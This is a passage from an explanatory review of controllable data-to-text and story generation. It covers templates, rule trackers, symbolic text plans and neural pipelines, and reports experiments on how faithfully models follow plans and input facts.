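Another remedy is to give the model the example's grammar without its words. In *Explicit Syntactic Guidance for Neural Text Generation*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing system that starts with a skeleton such as "[noun phrase] [verb phrase]" and fills it in level by level until no labels are left. The next level might be "he seems [clause]". A user can supply the skeleton of an example sentence or change any label along the way, for instance to turn a statement into a question.

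BLEU rose from 19.3 to 20.9 when the skeletons came from examples that annotators provided. Overlap with the original sentence, measured on the same scale, fell from 16.4 to 10.5, which is desirable in a paraphrase. Some of the gain may come from the examples themselves, if the annotators picked sentences with the same structure as the reference.

### Templates that the model learns itself

A retrieved example is a complete sentence, and the user cannot see which parts of it the model will treat as fixed. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2018), in *Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation*, trained a network to divide texts into a fixed frame and variable parts without anybody marking them. They used a hidden semi-Markov model, which treats a text as a series of segments of one to four words. Each segment belongs to a numbered state, which works like a category of phrase. After training, the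 model divided one restaurant description as follows (the numbers are the states):

[The Golden Palace]₅₅ [is a]₅₉ [coffee shop]₁₂ [providing]₃ [Indian]₅₀ [food]₁ …

State 55 usually holds the name of the restaurant, and state 50 usually holds the cuisine. The model is "hidden" because the training texts do not contain the state numbers, and "semi-Markov" because one state can produce several words before the next takes over. The probability of a text together with its states is a product over the segments:

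p(text, states | data) = ∏ p(state | previous state, data) × p(length | state) × p(words | state, data)

A neural network supplies the first and last factors, while all segment lengths up to four words are equally likely. During training, the program sums this probability over every possible way of dividing the text and numbering the segments, and adjusts the network to maximize the total for the real texts. It then finds the most probable division of each training text and takes the 100 most common sequences of states as its templates. To write about a new restaurant, the program fixes one template and searches for the most probable words to go with it.

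On the E2E test data, the best version reached a BLEU of 59.8, compared with 65.9 for a standard neural system and 43.8 for a simple program that swapped new values into an old sentence. On WikiBio the result was 34.8, about the same as an earlier neural system but well below the 43.7 of a newer one. So using readable states made the output somewhat less similar to the references.

A user can choose which template the system uses, and so control which facts it mentions and in what order. For a restaurant called Travellers Rest Beefeater, one template gave the rating and a nearby landmark, and another gave only the landmark. But a third produced the phrase "providing riverside food", and a fourth produced "serves 3 star food". The last two templates both contain state 50, which usually holds the cuisine. The database listed no cuisine for this restaurant, so the network used the location in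 one case and the rating in the other.

The program enforces the sequence of state numbers, since it searches only for texts that follow it, but it cannot enforce what each number means. A user can therefore fully control the template and still get nonsense. Wiseman and colleagues measured how consistently each state draws its words from the same field of the data. The average was 82% on E2E but only 38% on WikiBio, where about 1,700 fields share 135 states.

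The states make errors easier to trace. Anyone who sees state 50 around "riverside" can work out what went wrong, and a developer could exclude templates with that state when the cuisine is missing. When an ordinary neural system in the same study wrote that a scientist was at the "university of uk", nobody could tell whether the system had invented a university or garbled the country of residence. Learned templates also save people from writing templates by hand, although someone still has to look at typical phrases to find out what each state stands for. The user is largely limited to patterns common in the training texts. If no biography there starts with the employer, the program will not find a template that does.

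### Rules with a running progress report

Templates and examples show the model what a good text looks like, but some requirements are easier to state as a rule, such as "use the word *apple* in the first sentence, which must have 15 words". *Neural Rule-Execution Tracking Machine For Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that accepts such rules as logical formulas and, at every step, gives the decoder a record of how far the text has fulfilled each one.

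The formula itself goes into the encoder like any other text. Each condition in it also has a tracker, a short Python program that examines the text so far and returns one of three signals:

- not started
- in progress, with a number where one is useful, such as the words still to come
- satisfied

A fourth signal marks symbols such as "and", which need no tracking. Suppose the second sentence must have six words. During the first sentence, the tracker returns "not started". When the second begins, it counts down the remaining words, and after the sixth it returns "satisfied". A small network turns these signals into vectors, which the decoder uses whenever it refers back to the formula. If a rule offers alternatives, such as *orange* or *oranges*, the system marks all of them as satisfied as soon as one is. In early trials without this step, the model learned to leave conditions unfinished.

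Wang and colleagues tested the system on five-sentence stories, using T5-Base, a larger relative of T5-small. They counted a story as a success only if it met every condition:

| Rule | T5 | T5 with trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Four given words, each in a given sentence | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Four given words in a given order | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Two given words, each in a given sentence of an exact length | 15.0% | 78.8% |
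| The same, but an exact number of stop words (such as "the") may replace the length | 18.7% | 64.7% |

The trackers helped little with rules about words, which T5 already followed well, but helped a great deal with rules that involve counting. Story quality, as measured by ROUGE, stayed about the same. The trackers also helped with sentence positions that were new to the model. The researchers trained it on examples where the given words belonged only in the third, fourth or fifth sentence, then asked for them in the first or second. T5 alone put 19.7% of the words in the right sentence, and T5 with trackers put 97.7% there.

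The argument from opacity does not explain the jump from 15.0% to 78.8%, because both versions received the rule in the same readable form and the network's vectors were just as hard to interpret in both. Where the progress signals entered the network also mattered. When Wang and colleagues attached them to the encoder's output instead of feeding them into the decoder's attention to the rule, the success rate was 14.2%, no better than without them. The overload explanation fits better, since the trackers did the counting and the network had only to find the words.

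The trackers are exact, but nothing forces the decoder to follow them, so it can receive a correct count and still end the sentence too early. Wang and colleagues put the chance of an unfinished rule at less than 1%. That fits their test on sentences that had to include a few given concepts, where the system covered 99.5% of them, but not their test on stories with exact lengths, where about one in five failed. On the concepts test, a method that forced the words into the text reached 100%, but its sentences scored much worse on similarity to human ones.

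The main advantage for users is that they can easily edit the formulas, combining familiar conditions in new ways without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues say that users only have to write a new tracker to add a new type of condition. Their tests cover new sentence positions but not a new type of condition, so it is unclear whether the decoder would respond correctly to a tracker it wasn't trained with. The trackers also roughly doubled the running time, from 1.05 to 2.27 minutes for the concepts test with T5-Base.

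## Giving the model a symbolic plan of what to say and in what order

The trackers do the counting for the network, but the network still has to arrange the content. A text plan specifies that arrangement too. Moryossef and colleagues built a planning system for WebNLG, where each input contains one to seven facts. Their system is useful to study closely because its plans are fully symbolic and they measured separately how well the network followed them.

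### From facts to a plan

The planner treats the input as a graph. Each entity is a node, and each fact is an arrow from its subject to its object, labeled with the relation. Suppose the database adds a third fact to John's entry:

- (John, birthPlace, London)
- (John, employer, IBM)
- (IBM, headquarters, Armonk)

This graph has four nodes and three arrows. A text plan for it is a sequence of ordered trees, one per sentence. Each tree starts at one entity and branches out along the arrows, either forwards ("John works for IBM") or backwards ("IBM employs John"). One entity can have several branches, as in "John works for IBM and was born in London". A branch can also continue from the entity it reaches, as in "John works for IBM, which has its headquarters in Armonk".

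Here are two possible plans, with brackets around whatever hangs from a branch:

- Plan A: John → employer [ IBM → headquarters [ Armonk ] ] → birthPlace [ London ]
- Plan B: IBM ← employer [ John → birthPlace [ London ] ] followed by IBM → headquarters [ Armonk ]

Plan A specifies one sentence that mentions John, IBM, Armonk and London in that order, such as "John works for IBM, which has its headquarters in Armonk, and was born in London." Plan B specifies two sentences, such as "IBM employs John, who was born in London. IBM has its headquarters in Armonk."

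A plan matches the input only if every fact appears in it exactly once, with its arrow pointing in either direction. Both plans do, since each has one *employer*, one *headquarters* and one *birthPlace* arrow between the right entities. A plan that left out Armonk or gave the birthplace twice would not. The planner never produces such a plan, because it builds candidates by going through every possible way to group the facts and order each group. It uses no learned component that could lose or invent a fact.

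### Choosing a plan

Most candidate plans would make odd texts, so the planner has to rank them. It learns what a normal plan looks like from the WebNLG training texts. Those texts come without plans, so a program reconstructed the plans by locating the entities in each text and searching for a plan with the same sentence breaks and entity order. It found one for 76% of the texts, which gave 13,828 pairs of plan and text.

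The planner multiplies four kinds of probability, all estimated by counting in these reconstructed plans:

- how often texts express each relation forwards or backwards (*manager* is backwards, as in "is managed by", 68% of the time)
- how many backward relations a text with this number of facts usually has
- how texts of this size divide their facts among sentences, e.g. seven facts as three, two and two
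- how often one relation follows another within a sentence, since a birthplace and a birth date, for example, tend to go together

With invented probabilities, the calculation for the two plans looks like this:

| Factor | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each relation | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| Number of backward relations | 0.6 (none) | 0.3 (one) |
| Facts per sentence | 0.5 (three) | 0.3 (two, then one) |
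| Which relation follows which | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.008 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.040 |
| Product | 0.0012 | 0.0005 |

The last factor includes the chance that a sentence ends after its final relation. Plan A scores highest, mainly because texts rarely start from the employer. The table shows this, and a developer who disagrees can change the number responsible. An editor who always wants the employer before the birthplace could also have a program delete every plan that breaks this rule before scoring. Moryossef and colleagues mention such user constraints as a possibility but did not test them.

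The scores are crude because they ignore what earlier sentences were about and order sentences only by how many facts each contains. The plan for the astronaut William Anders included all seven facts but put his retirement in 1969 before his birth in 1933, which is an unusual order for a biography.

### Turning the plan into sentences

The realiser is an ordinary neural translation model that translates the bracketed plan into English one sentence at a time. The model copies a placeholder for each entity, and a program later replaces it with the real name. The model therefore processes only a few facts at once and doesn't have to spell names. But it generates each sentence without access to the others, so it has no information about when "he" would be clear, and all three sentences about the astronaut begin with "William Anders".

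Moryossef and colleagues compared this system with a strong end-to-end network, which had its own component for keeping track of the facts already covered. The first author checked the output of both systems for 139 inputs with 440 facts in total, without knowing which system had written which text. All the relations came from categories in the training data:

| System | Omitted | Wrongly worded | Added or repeated | BLEU | Estimated chance of an error in a seven-fact text |
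|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 41 | 39 | 29 | 46.5 | 86% |
| With plans | 6 | 17 | 3 | 47.4 | 35% |

A fact counts as wrongly worded if the text states the wrong relation. The end-to-end system made four times as many errors, but the BLEU scores, which cover the whole test set, barely differ. Crowdworkers who compared the texts for fluency also had almost no preference.

The last column is calculated from the error counts. The planned system made 26 errors in 440 facts, or 5.9%. If errors occur independently at that rate, and an addition counts as one faulty fact, the chance of at least one error in seven facts is 1 − 0.941⁷, or 35%. The true figure would be lower if errors cluster, and higher if longer texts have a higher error rate, which is a real possibility because the 139 inputs averaged only about three facts each. So even with plans, perhaps a third of the longest texts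 would need correction.

Both systems used small networks trained for this task. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) found that current language models, even without a plan, omit and contradict fewer facts than fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models' errors also increase faster with the number of facts.

### What the plan settles and what it leaves open

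The plan cut omissions by 85% and additions by 90%, but wrong wordings by only 56%. This makes sense given how the system works. The program calls the realiser once for each planned sentence, so no sentence can go missing, but within a sentence the plan is only soft guidance. (Other systems enforce a plan during decoding.)

To measure adherence, Moryossef and colleagues counted how many sentence plans produced a sentence containing all the requested entities. They did this for the highest-scoring plan and for random plans from the top 1% and top 10%:

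| Plans | Familiar relations | Unfamiliar relations |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| Top 1% | 95.9% | 45.3% |
| Top 10% | 93.6% | 41.3% |

When all the entities appeared, they were in the right order at least 99.9% of the time. But many texts need several sentences. Again assuming that sentences are independent, about 97% of three-sentence texts would contain every entity if each sentence had a 98.9% chance of including all of its own, compared with only about 30% if that chance were 66.7%.

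Less probable plans also lead to more omissions, presumably because the realiser was trained on fewer plans like them. The realiser follows the planner's first choice well, but a user who accepts that choice exercises no control. Asking for an unusual structure instead makes the realiser more likely to omit a fact.

A sentence can pass this test and still be false. One text in the paper's appendix contains "Apollo 8 was a crew member on William Anders". Both entities appear, probably in the planned order, but the realiser seems to have turned a backward relation into a forward one. The test can't detect this error because it checks only entities.

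### The cost of trying every plan

The number of possible plans rises from 12 for two facts to 1,295 for a four-fact graph in the paper, 9,460 for a five-fact graph and 171,024 for a six-fact graph. The exact number depends on how the facts connect, but it grows fast because *n* facts can go in *n*! orders and each fact can be expressed in two directions. That makes *n*! × 2ⁿ plans in which every fact gets its own sentence. For seven facts, that is 5,040 × 128 = 645,120, before counting any plans that combine facts.

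The original planner took an average of 250 seconds for an input with seven facts. The same three researchers cut this to 0.0025 seconds in *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation*. Their new planner walks through the graph once instead of listing all the routes. At each step, a small neural network chooses whether to follow another arrow or go back. The program deletes the arrows it has used and starts a new sentence from those that remain, until none are left.

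This planner still guarantees that every fact appears exactly once, even though a network now makes all the choices. The network can choose badly, but the program lets it follow only unused arrows and continues until none remain. This works without anyone understanding the network's vectors, because a program can completely restrict the form of a plan.

The researchers also made the realiser follow the plan more closely. They labeled each symbol in the plan as an entity, a relation or a bracket, which reduced the number of texts with missing entities by 18% for familiar relations and 16% for unfamiliar ones. They then had the realiser write five versions of each sentence, and a program picked one whose entities matched the plan. At least one version matched in 99.8% of cases for familiar relations and 72.3% for unfamiliar ones. If none did, the system tried another plan.

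A new check of 440 facts shows what this achieved:

| System | Omitted | Wrongly worded | Added or repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner, no matching | 6 | 17 | 3 |
| Original planner with matching | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Fast planner with matching | 2 | 30 | 4 |

With the original planner, matching eliminated omissions and additions but had little effect on wrong wordings, because it compares only entities. The system with the fast planner produced about twice as many wrong wordings, and so made more errors overall than the original system without matching. The paper doesn't explain why. BLEU again barely reflected the extra errors, falling only from 46.9 to 46.5 with the change of planner.

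The last addition replaces repeated names with pronouns or shorter names. A list of permitted pronouns for each type of entity prevents the program from calling John "she", and a language model picks the option that fits best. In a manual check of 1,177 cases, 92.2% referred to the right entity. The others included ambiguous pronouns, as in "John is Bob's father. He works as a nurse." This step runs after the matching, so the matching cannot catch its errors.

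### Pipelines made of neural networks

These results leave open whether a plan has to be symbolic, or whether it is enough to split the work into steps. Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Neural data-to-text generation*, tested the second possibility by building a pipeline almost entirely from neural networks. Separate networks order the facts, divide them into sentences, choose phrases and choose names or pronouns. Simple rules then set the verb forms and articles. The researchers built one version from gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read the input one token at a time, and one from transformers, the design behind current language models. They compared each with an end-to-end network of the same type:

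| System | BLEU, familiar domains | BLEU, unfamiliar domains | Texts with all input facts | Texts with added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU pipeline | 55.8 | 38.6 | 67% | 1% |
| GRU end-to-end | 57.2 | 6.3 | 47% | 41% |
| Transformer pipeline | 56.4 | 38.9 | 68% | 8% |
| Transformer end-to-end | 50.8 | 5.9 | 39% | 53% |

The last two columns come from a manual check of 75 texts per system. In familiar domains, the GRU end-to-end system had a slightly higher BLEU than the pipeline. In unfamiliar domains, both end-to-end systems failed almost completely. Given facts about the singer Ace Wilder, the transformer wrote, "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." The transformer pipeline wrote that Ace Wilder was a songwriter born in Sweden. This is correct but omits the year of birth and that Wilder is a solo singer.

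Splitting the work into steps clearly helped, as the overload explanation predicts. But the neural pipelines lost many facts because nothing stopped the early steps from dropping them. In the GRU pipeline, 77% of outputs contained all the input facts after the ordering step, 73% after the division into sentences, and 67% in the final text, so most of the loss occurred before the system chose any words. In unfamiliar domains, the ordering network matched a human order only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a random order.

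A much simpler pipeline, which used the most common order, division and phrasing from the training data, avoided the early losses. Its plans contained every fact in all 75 cases, and 75% of its texts did, more than with either neural pipeline, though human raters found its texts somewhat less fluent than the GRU pipeline's. A fully rule-based system, UPF-FORGe, expressed all the facts in 91% of its texts and never added any. However, its developers had written rules for all the domains, so it wasn't really tested on unfamiliar ones.

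The pipeline texts followed the planned order and sentence division in about 80% of cases. So a pipeline can fail because the plan is already missing something or because the text departs from the plan.

### A plan that consists of one token

Some requirements concern only one decision, such as the number of sentences. In *Can Neural Generators for Dialogue Learn Sentence Planning and Discourse Structuring?*, Reed, Oraby and Walker (2018) tested whether one extra input token could control such a decision. They trained a network on 64,442 restaurant descriptions from a rule-based generator, so they knew the exact sentence plan behind each one.

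Without a token specifying the number of sentences, the network produced the same number as the reference 21.6% of the time. With the token, it produced the requested number 99.5% of the time. The researchers then requested every possible number of sentences for each of 31 inputs, making 196 requests in total. Accuracy fell to 84%, and all 31 errors occurred when the request was for the largest possible number, with one fact per sentence. Each input had one such request, so the network must have failed all of them. Only about 1.3% of the training texts had one fact per sentence.

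Another experiment concerned a way of avoiding repetition. If a restaurant has a low rating and a low cost, the text can say that it has "a low rating and cost". The training data included this construction for "low" and "average" but never for "high". Most of the test inputs required it for "high":

| Extra token | Correct, all 408 inputs | Correct, the 288 inputs with "high" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 0% |
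| Whether to combine the two (yes or no) | 99% | 98% |
| Which value to combine (or none) | 36% | 9% |

These figures imply that all three versions got nearly all of the other 120 inputs right, so the token had little effect except on the new combination. The more detailed token did much worse than a simple yes or no, which surprised the researchers. This is most likely because the network had seen "high" as a rating and as a price, but never in this token's position, so it hadn't learned what "high" meant there. A symbol that people understand immediately may therefore not work for the network, so a developer who adds a new value to a plan format should test it.

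A token can also get a network to use a construction that it would otherwise rarely use. In a test with 500 restaurants that had both good and bad features, the network produced a contrast ("cheap, but the service is poor") 13 times without the token and 422 times with it. Of those 422 contrasts, 75% were correct.

### A plan as an ordered list

*Plan-then-Generate* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2021) introduced PlanGen, a system that uses a plan between these two extremes. The plan is a list of field names or relations in the desired order, such as "employer, headquarters, birthPlace". This format also works for tables, but it leaves the direction of each relation and the sentence breaks to the realiser.

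Su and colleagues use a film example to show how a plan can keep the same facts and change only their order to suit the question. The answer should start with Evelyn if someone asks who played her in *Kids in Love*, and with the actor, Alma Jodorowsky, if someone asks what role Jodorowsky played.

A neural planner assigns each field a position or marks it for omission. This helps with tables that have irrelevant columns, but the plan no longer guarantees that every fact appears. For 72% of WebNLG inputs, the neural planner's plan matched one that a person had used, compared with 47% for the older scoring method of Moryossef and colleagues. The older method is still the better choice when every fact must appear.

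The realiser is BART, a network already trained on a large amount of general text. Su and colleagues trained it further with a reward for following the plan. A program replaces the values in each generated text with their field names to recover the plan that the text followed. The reward is the sum of two BLEU scores, one comparing this recovered plan with the requested one and the other comparing the text with the reference.

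PlanGen reached a BLEU of 60.5 on WebNLG, compared with 47.2 for the system of Moryossef and colleagues. Most of that gain probably comes from the earlier training on general text, because a similar network without plans scored 59.7. On ToTTo, a collection of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions, Su and colleagues measured each component separately:

| System | BLEU | Match with the reference structure |
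|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 47.5 | 43.9 |
| With a predicted plan | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| With a predicted plan and the reward | 49.1 | 62.3 |
| With the reference plan and the reward | 54.4 | 80.3 |

The last column applies BLEU to the order of the fields instead of to the words. Plans changed the structure far more than the overall score, so they are more useful for controlling order than for improving the text overall.

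Raters also scored 200 examples from 0 to 2 for how accurately the text followed its plan. The average was 1.74 for predicted plans and 1.55 for randomly shuffled ones. Faithfulness to the data hardly changed (1.79 and 1.78), so when a plan was unusual, the realiser mostly kept the facts but departed from the order. One shuffled plan put the opponent first and the team last in a sentence about a football match. The generated sentence began "The Colonials defeated Texas Western" and ended "by George Washington Colonials", so it named the winners twice.

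Large language models can work from an ordered list without special training, but they don't always follow it. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested whether 36 models could write a sentence using four given words, such as *dog*, *catch*, *throw*, *frisbee*, in a given order. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, included 98.9% of the words but got the complete order right only about 74% of the time. The test covered all 24 orders of each set of words, some of them very awkward, and the models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. Still, the realiser that Moryossef and colleagues trained on plans made almost no ordering errors, though it was a far smaller network.

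### When the input is not a short list of facts

In all these systems, somebody has already listed the facts. To summarize a long story, the planner first has to work out what happened, and it can get this wrong. Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, trained a small language model to write a list of events and then a summary based on it. The summaries included 92% of the planned events, but only 74% of their claims were true to the story, about the same as without a plan (75%), because the plans contained invented events. When the researchers supplied better plans from a stronger model, the share of true claims rose to 85%. The small model followed these plans but sometimes added inventions of its own. These figures come from only five stories, so the small differences mean little, but they show that following a plan closely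 is of limited value if the plan is wrong.

Adherence to the plan is also harder to maintain over long texts. In book-length generation, *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports that the score for following the chapter plan peaked at 73.1% in the first chapter and then gradually declined.

Rules can restrict what goes into the plan even when the input is a set of numbers too large for every fact to be listed. *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on projections of COVID-19 under different vaccination policies. A moderately sized set of projections has about 1.6 million entries. The system arranges the policies, age groups and other dimensions in a hierarchy, and its rules determine which comparisons are valid. For example, it may compare two scenarios that differ only in who gets a booster, but not two that also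 differ in how well the virus escapes immunity. It selects the most informative comparisons, and a language model turns them into prose.

Datta and colleagues tested the system on three reports and compared it with GPT-5.5, which received a sample of the data and no plan:

| Report | EpiNarrate: correct numerical claims | EpiNarrate: coverage | GPT-5.5: correct numerical claims | GPT-5.5: coverage |
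|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 17 | 100% of 26 | 0.62 | 100% of 15 | 0.28 |
| Round 18 | 89% of 34 | 0.44 | 88% of 28 | 0.40 |
| Round 19 | 100% of 30 | 0.78 | 100% of 13 | 0.35 |

Coverage is the share of the main findings in the experts' report that the generated report includes, with half credit for partial matches. GPT-5.5 was about as accurate but missed more of the findings, so the plan seems to help a strong model mainly in choosing what to say. When Datta and colleagues removed the hierarchy, coverage for one report fell from 0.78 to 0.28, but the numerical claims remained correct. Three reports are a very small sample, and a language model did the scoring.

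They also tried a system without these rules, in which a language model planned the report in one call and wrote it in another. It sometimes lost details between the two steps. One of its reports projected 1,707 deaths but left out the scenario, so readers couldn't tell which vaccination policy the number was for.

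## Checking whether the model follows its guidance

A model can depart from a plan even when the plan is correct. The network turns the plan into vectors like the rest of its input, so both the plan and what the network learned in training influence which word it chooses. The two often favor the same word, so the model seems to follow the plan perfectly until they favor different ones.

Suppose the input gives 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, which took place in 1620, and the text so far is "The Battle of White Mountain took place in". For simplicity, assume each year is one token and there are no other candidates. If 2013 has a score of 5 because of the input, and 1620 has a score of 2 because of the training, softmax gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%. If the battle were more famous and 1620 had a score of 6, the probability of 2013 would fall to 27%, and greedy decoding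 would print 1620 every time. The input is the same in both cases, and nothing in the calculation marks 2013 as required.

### Facts that contradict the training data

The scores in this example are invented, but the altered date comes from a real experiment. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested how often models depart from facts that conflict with their training. They turned questions and answers about Czech and Slovak local knowledge into sets of one to nine fact triples. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real entities of the same type, such as a different date, and fictional versions by inserting invented names, for a total of 2,847 sets.

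Nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, expressed each set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The prompt told them to use only the given facts and to preserve all numbers and dates. Another model, Kimi K3, judged the faithfulness of all 102,492 texts on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the sets that existed in all three versions:

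| Models | True facts | Fictional facts | Counterfactual facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (two models) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium (four models) | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small (three models) | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Counterfactual facts lowered the average score by only 0.049 points before rounding. Under the judge's instructions, a text with one wrong detail and no other fault gets a 4. If all the extra errors were of this kind, about one more text in 20 would contain an error, or one more in 50 for the large models. The output language affected scores far more. The small models averaged 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, often because they failed to write in Upper Sorbian.

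The models may not have recognized the false facts as false, which would have left no conflict to measure. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify each set of facts as true, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the small ones did about as well as random guessing (33%). But sorting the texts by the models' own classifications didn't reveal a large effect. The large models scored 4.94 on sets they classified as true and 4.92 on sets they classified as counterfactual, while the medium models scored slightly higher on sets they classified as counterfactual. Only the small models showed a clear drop, from 3.88 to 3.44, and their classifications were hardly better than chance.

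Individual failures can still be serious. Llama 4 Scout, one of the medium models, received the date 2013 for the battle and wrote 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. These corrections would be welcome if the database contained a mistake. But if a company had just moved its headquarters, a model that replaced the new city in the database with the old one from its training texts would introduce an error that many readers would not notice.

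Kochelka and colleagues explicitly told the models to treat every fact as authoritative and not to correct it, even if it seemed false, but this did not help. The average score changed by −0.012, and nearly half of the texts did not change at all. The models ran with reasoning switched off or set to low, so current models with more reasoning may do better. For dates and numbers, a developer can have a program compare the output with the database instead of relying on the model.

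### How the choice of judge changed the result

The size of this effect depends on the judge. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts, the penalty for counterfactual facts was 0.177 points, more than three times as large. With DeepSeek as the only judge, the study would have seemed to show a clear conflict between the input and what the models learned in training.

Kochelka and colleagues had reason to trust Kimi more than DeepSeek. They scored 540 texts by hand, used them to improve the judge's instructions, and then scored 108 new ones. They measured each model's agreement with the hand scores using a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Kimi reached 0.71 on both samples, while DeepSeek fell from 0.56 to 0.35. They had tuned the instructions on DeepSeek's output, so its result on the first sample was probably too high.

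The judge, Kimi, was biased too. On the hand-scored texts, its scores were higher than the human annotators' by 0.35 points for true facts but by only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This difference of 0.19 points is almost four times the effect Kimi was supposed to measure. Simply subtracting the bias would not work, because the sample contained more difficult texts than the full collection. But the bias is large enough that it could account for the whole effect.

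Telling the judge which facts were false did not solve the problem. It raised DeepSeek's scores by 0.15 points and reduced its agreement with people. A better precaution is to compare the judge's scores with people's separately for each condition. If a developer wants to know whether a model follows unusual plans less closely than usual ones, the judge must be about equally strict with both, and a single agreement figure for all texts cannot show whether it is.

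### Stories from a symbolic agenda

Stories are harder to check because one planned event can be worded in many ways. "I went to the shop" and "I drove to the supermarket" both describe a trip to the store. In *A Hybrid Model for Globally Coherent Story Generation*, Zhai, Demberg and colleagues (2019) studied simple stories about ten everyday activities, such as grocery shopping or baking a cake. They had only about 1,000 stories for training, too few for the network to learn the usual order of events reliably.

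A symbolic planner therefore chooses the order of events. For each activity, it samples a path through a graph whose arrows lead from earlier events to later ones. For baking a cake, a path might go from choosing a recipe to either getting or buying the ingredients, and then to adding them. Because people don't mention every step, the planner also leaves out some events, but never two in a row. Whether it leaves out an event depends on how often that event follows its predecessor in the training stories. The resulting ordered list of events is called an agenda.

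The neural realiser receives two events at a time, the one it has just described and the one it should describe next. After each word, it predicts both the next word and whether the current event is complete. If the event is complete, the system moves on to the next one in the agenda.

About ten raters per story checked which agenda events appeared, and scored other qualities. The table converts their scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

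| Source of the story | Agenda events found | Plausible order | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 86% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Network with agenda | 71% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Network with randomly chosen events | 50% | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Plain network without agenda | – | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The agenda greatly improved the stories' order and kept them on topic, whereas the plain network's shopping story ended at airport security. The stories with an agenda got a higher relevance score than the human ones, perhaps because they were shorter and had less room for digressions.

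The 71% figure probably understates adherence. Raters found only 86% of the events that annotators had marked in the human stories. Zhai and colleagues explain that some descriptions were not explicit enough for raters to recognize. If raters missed the same share of events in the generated stories, the true figure would be about 83% (0.71 / 0.86). This correction is rough because the raters agreed only moderately with each other.

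Other events really were missing, because the network sometimes predicted too early that an event was complete. In a story about planting a tree, the symbolic planner's agenda included adding fertilizer, but the text went straight from putting soil in the hole to watering it. A program that counts events cannot prevent such omissions if it relies on the network to detect when each event is finished.

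The random agendas show that the network responded to the order it received. In one of its shopping stories, the shopper put the items in the cart before driving to the store. Coverage also fell from 71% to 50%, although the realiser was the same. The network had rarely or never seen such pairs of events in training. The realiser of Moryossef and colleagues similarly omitted more entities when relations were unfamiliar. A poor plan can therefore cause poor adherence, which makes the two faults harder to separate.

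### A better plot that the model followed slightly less

When a story can be about anything, nobody can draw a graph of all the possible events. In *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) instead used one neural network to write the plot and a second to turn the plot into a story. Both networks were versions of BART, which Su and colleagues also used, and both were trained on stories that Reddit users had written in response to short prompts.

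The plot is a sequence of verbs with labeled participants, roughly "light – fill – sky" and "stars – begin – to fade". The training stories came without plots in this form, so a program extracted them. The researchers tried to improve the network's plots with five classifiers inspired by Aristotle's *Poetics*. Three assess the choice and order of events, one assesses which character appears at each point, and one assesses whether the plot fits the prompt. Each learned to distinguish real plots from damaged ones, such as plots with the verbs in the wrong order ("ended, lived, born"). While the network writes a plot, the system combines the network's probabilities with the classifiers' weighted scores and favors the options that do well on both.

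Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured how many of the plot's words appeared in the story in the planned order:

| Plot | Verbs in the story | Other plot words in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Without the classifiers | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| With the classifiers | 72.0% | 72.4% |

The story network followed the improved plots slightly less closely than the ordinary ones. But three people per prompt compared stories for 110 prompts, and they preferred the stories with improved plots to those with ordinary plots or no plot, for both relevance and overall quality. A developer who looked only at adherence would therefore have rejected the system that people preferred in these comparisons. When raters instead scored each story from 1 to 5, the three systems' scores were too close to separate.

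The measure may explain part of the small drop, since it counts words. A story that replaces "fade" with "grow dim" follows the plot but scores lower. The measure also doesn't account for whether the missing quarter of the words mattered to the story. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expect the improved plots to help even more with a story network that uses more of the plot, but they did not test this.

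This result also bears on the argument from opacity. Tang and colleagues list this system and that of Zhai and colleagues as traditional techniques that guide neural models, but here a neural network writes the plots. The researchers assessed the plots only with automatic measures because the notation is hard for people to read. The improved plots still led to better stories, so a plan does not have to be easy to read to guide a network. The advantage of a readable plan is that people can edit it and find its mistakes.

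### Planners that reason about causes

The agenda graph records what usually happens next, but not why. A logic-based story planner uses a formal description of the story world, in which each action has preconditions that must be true before it can happen and effects that are true afterwards. For example, a character can give away a stone only if they have it, and afterwards the recipient has it. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the author's goals. According to *WhatELSE* (2025), this guarantees that the events are causally sound, but someone has to write the formal description by hand, and the effort limits how large and complex the stories can be.

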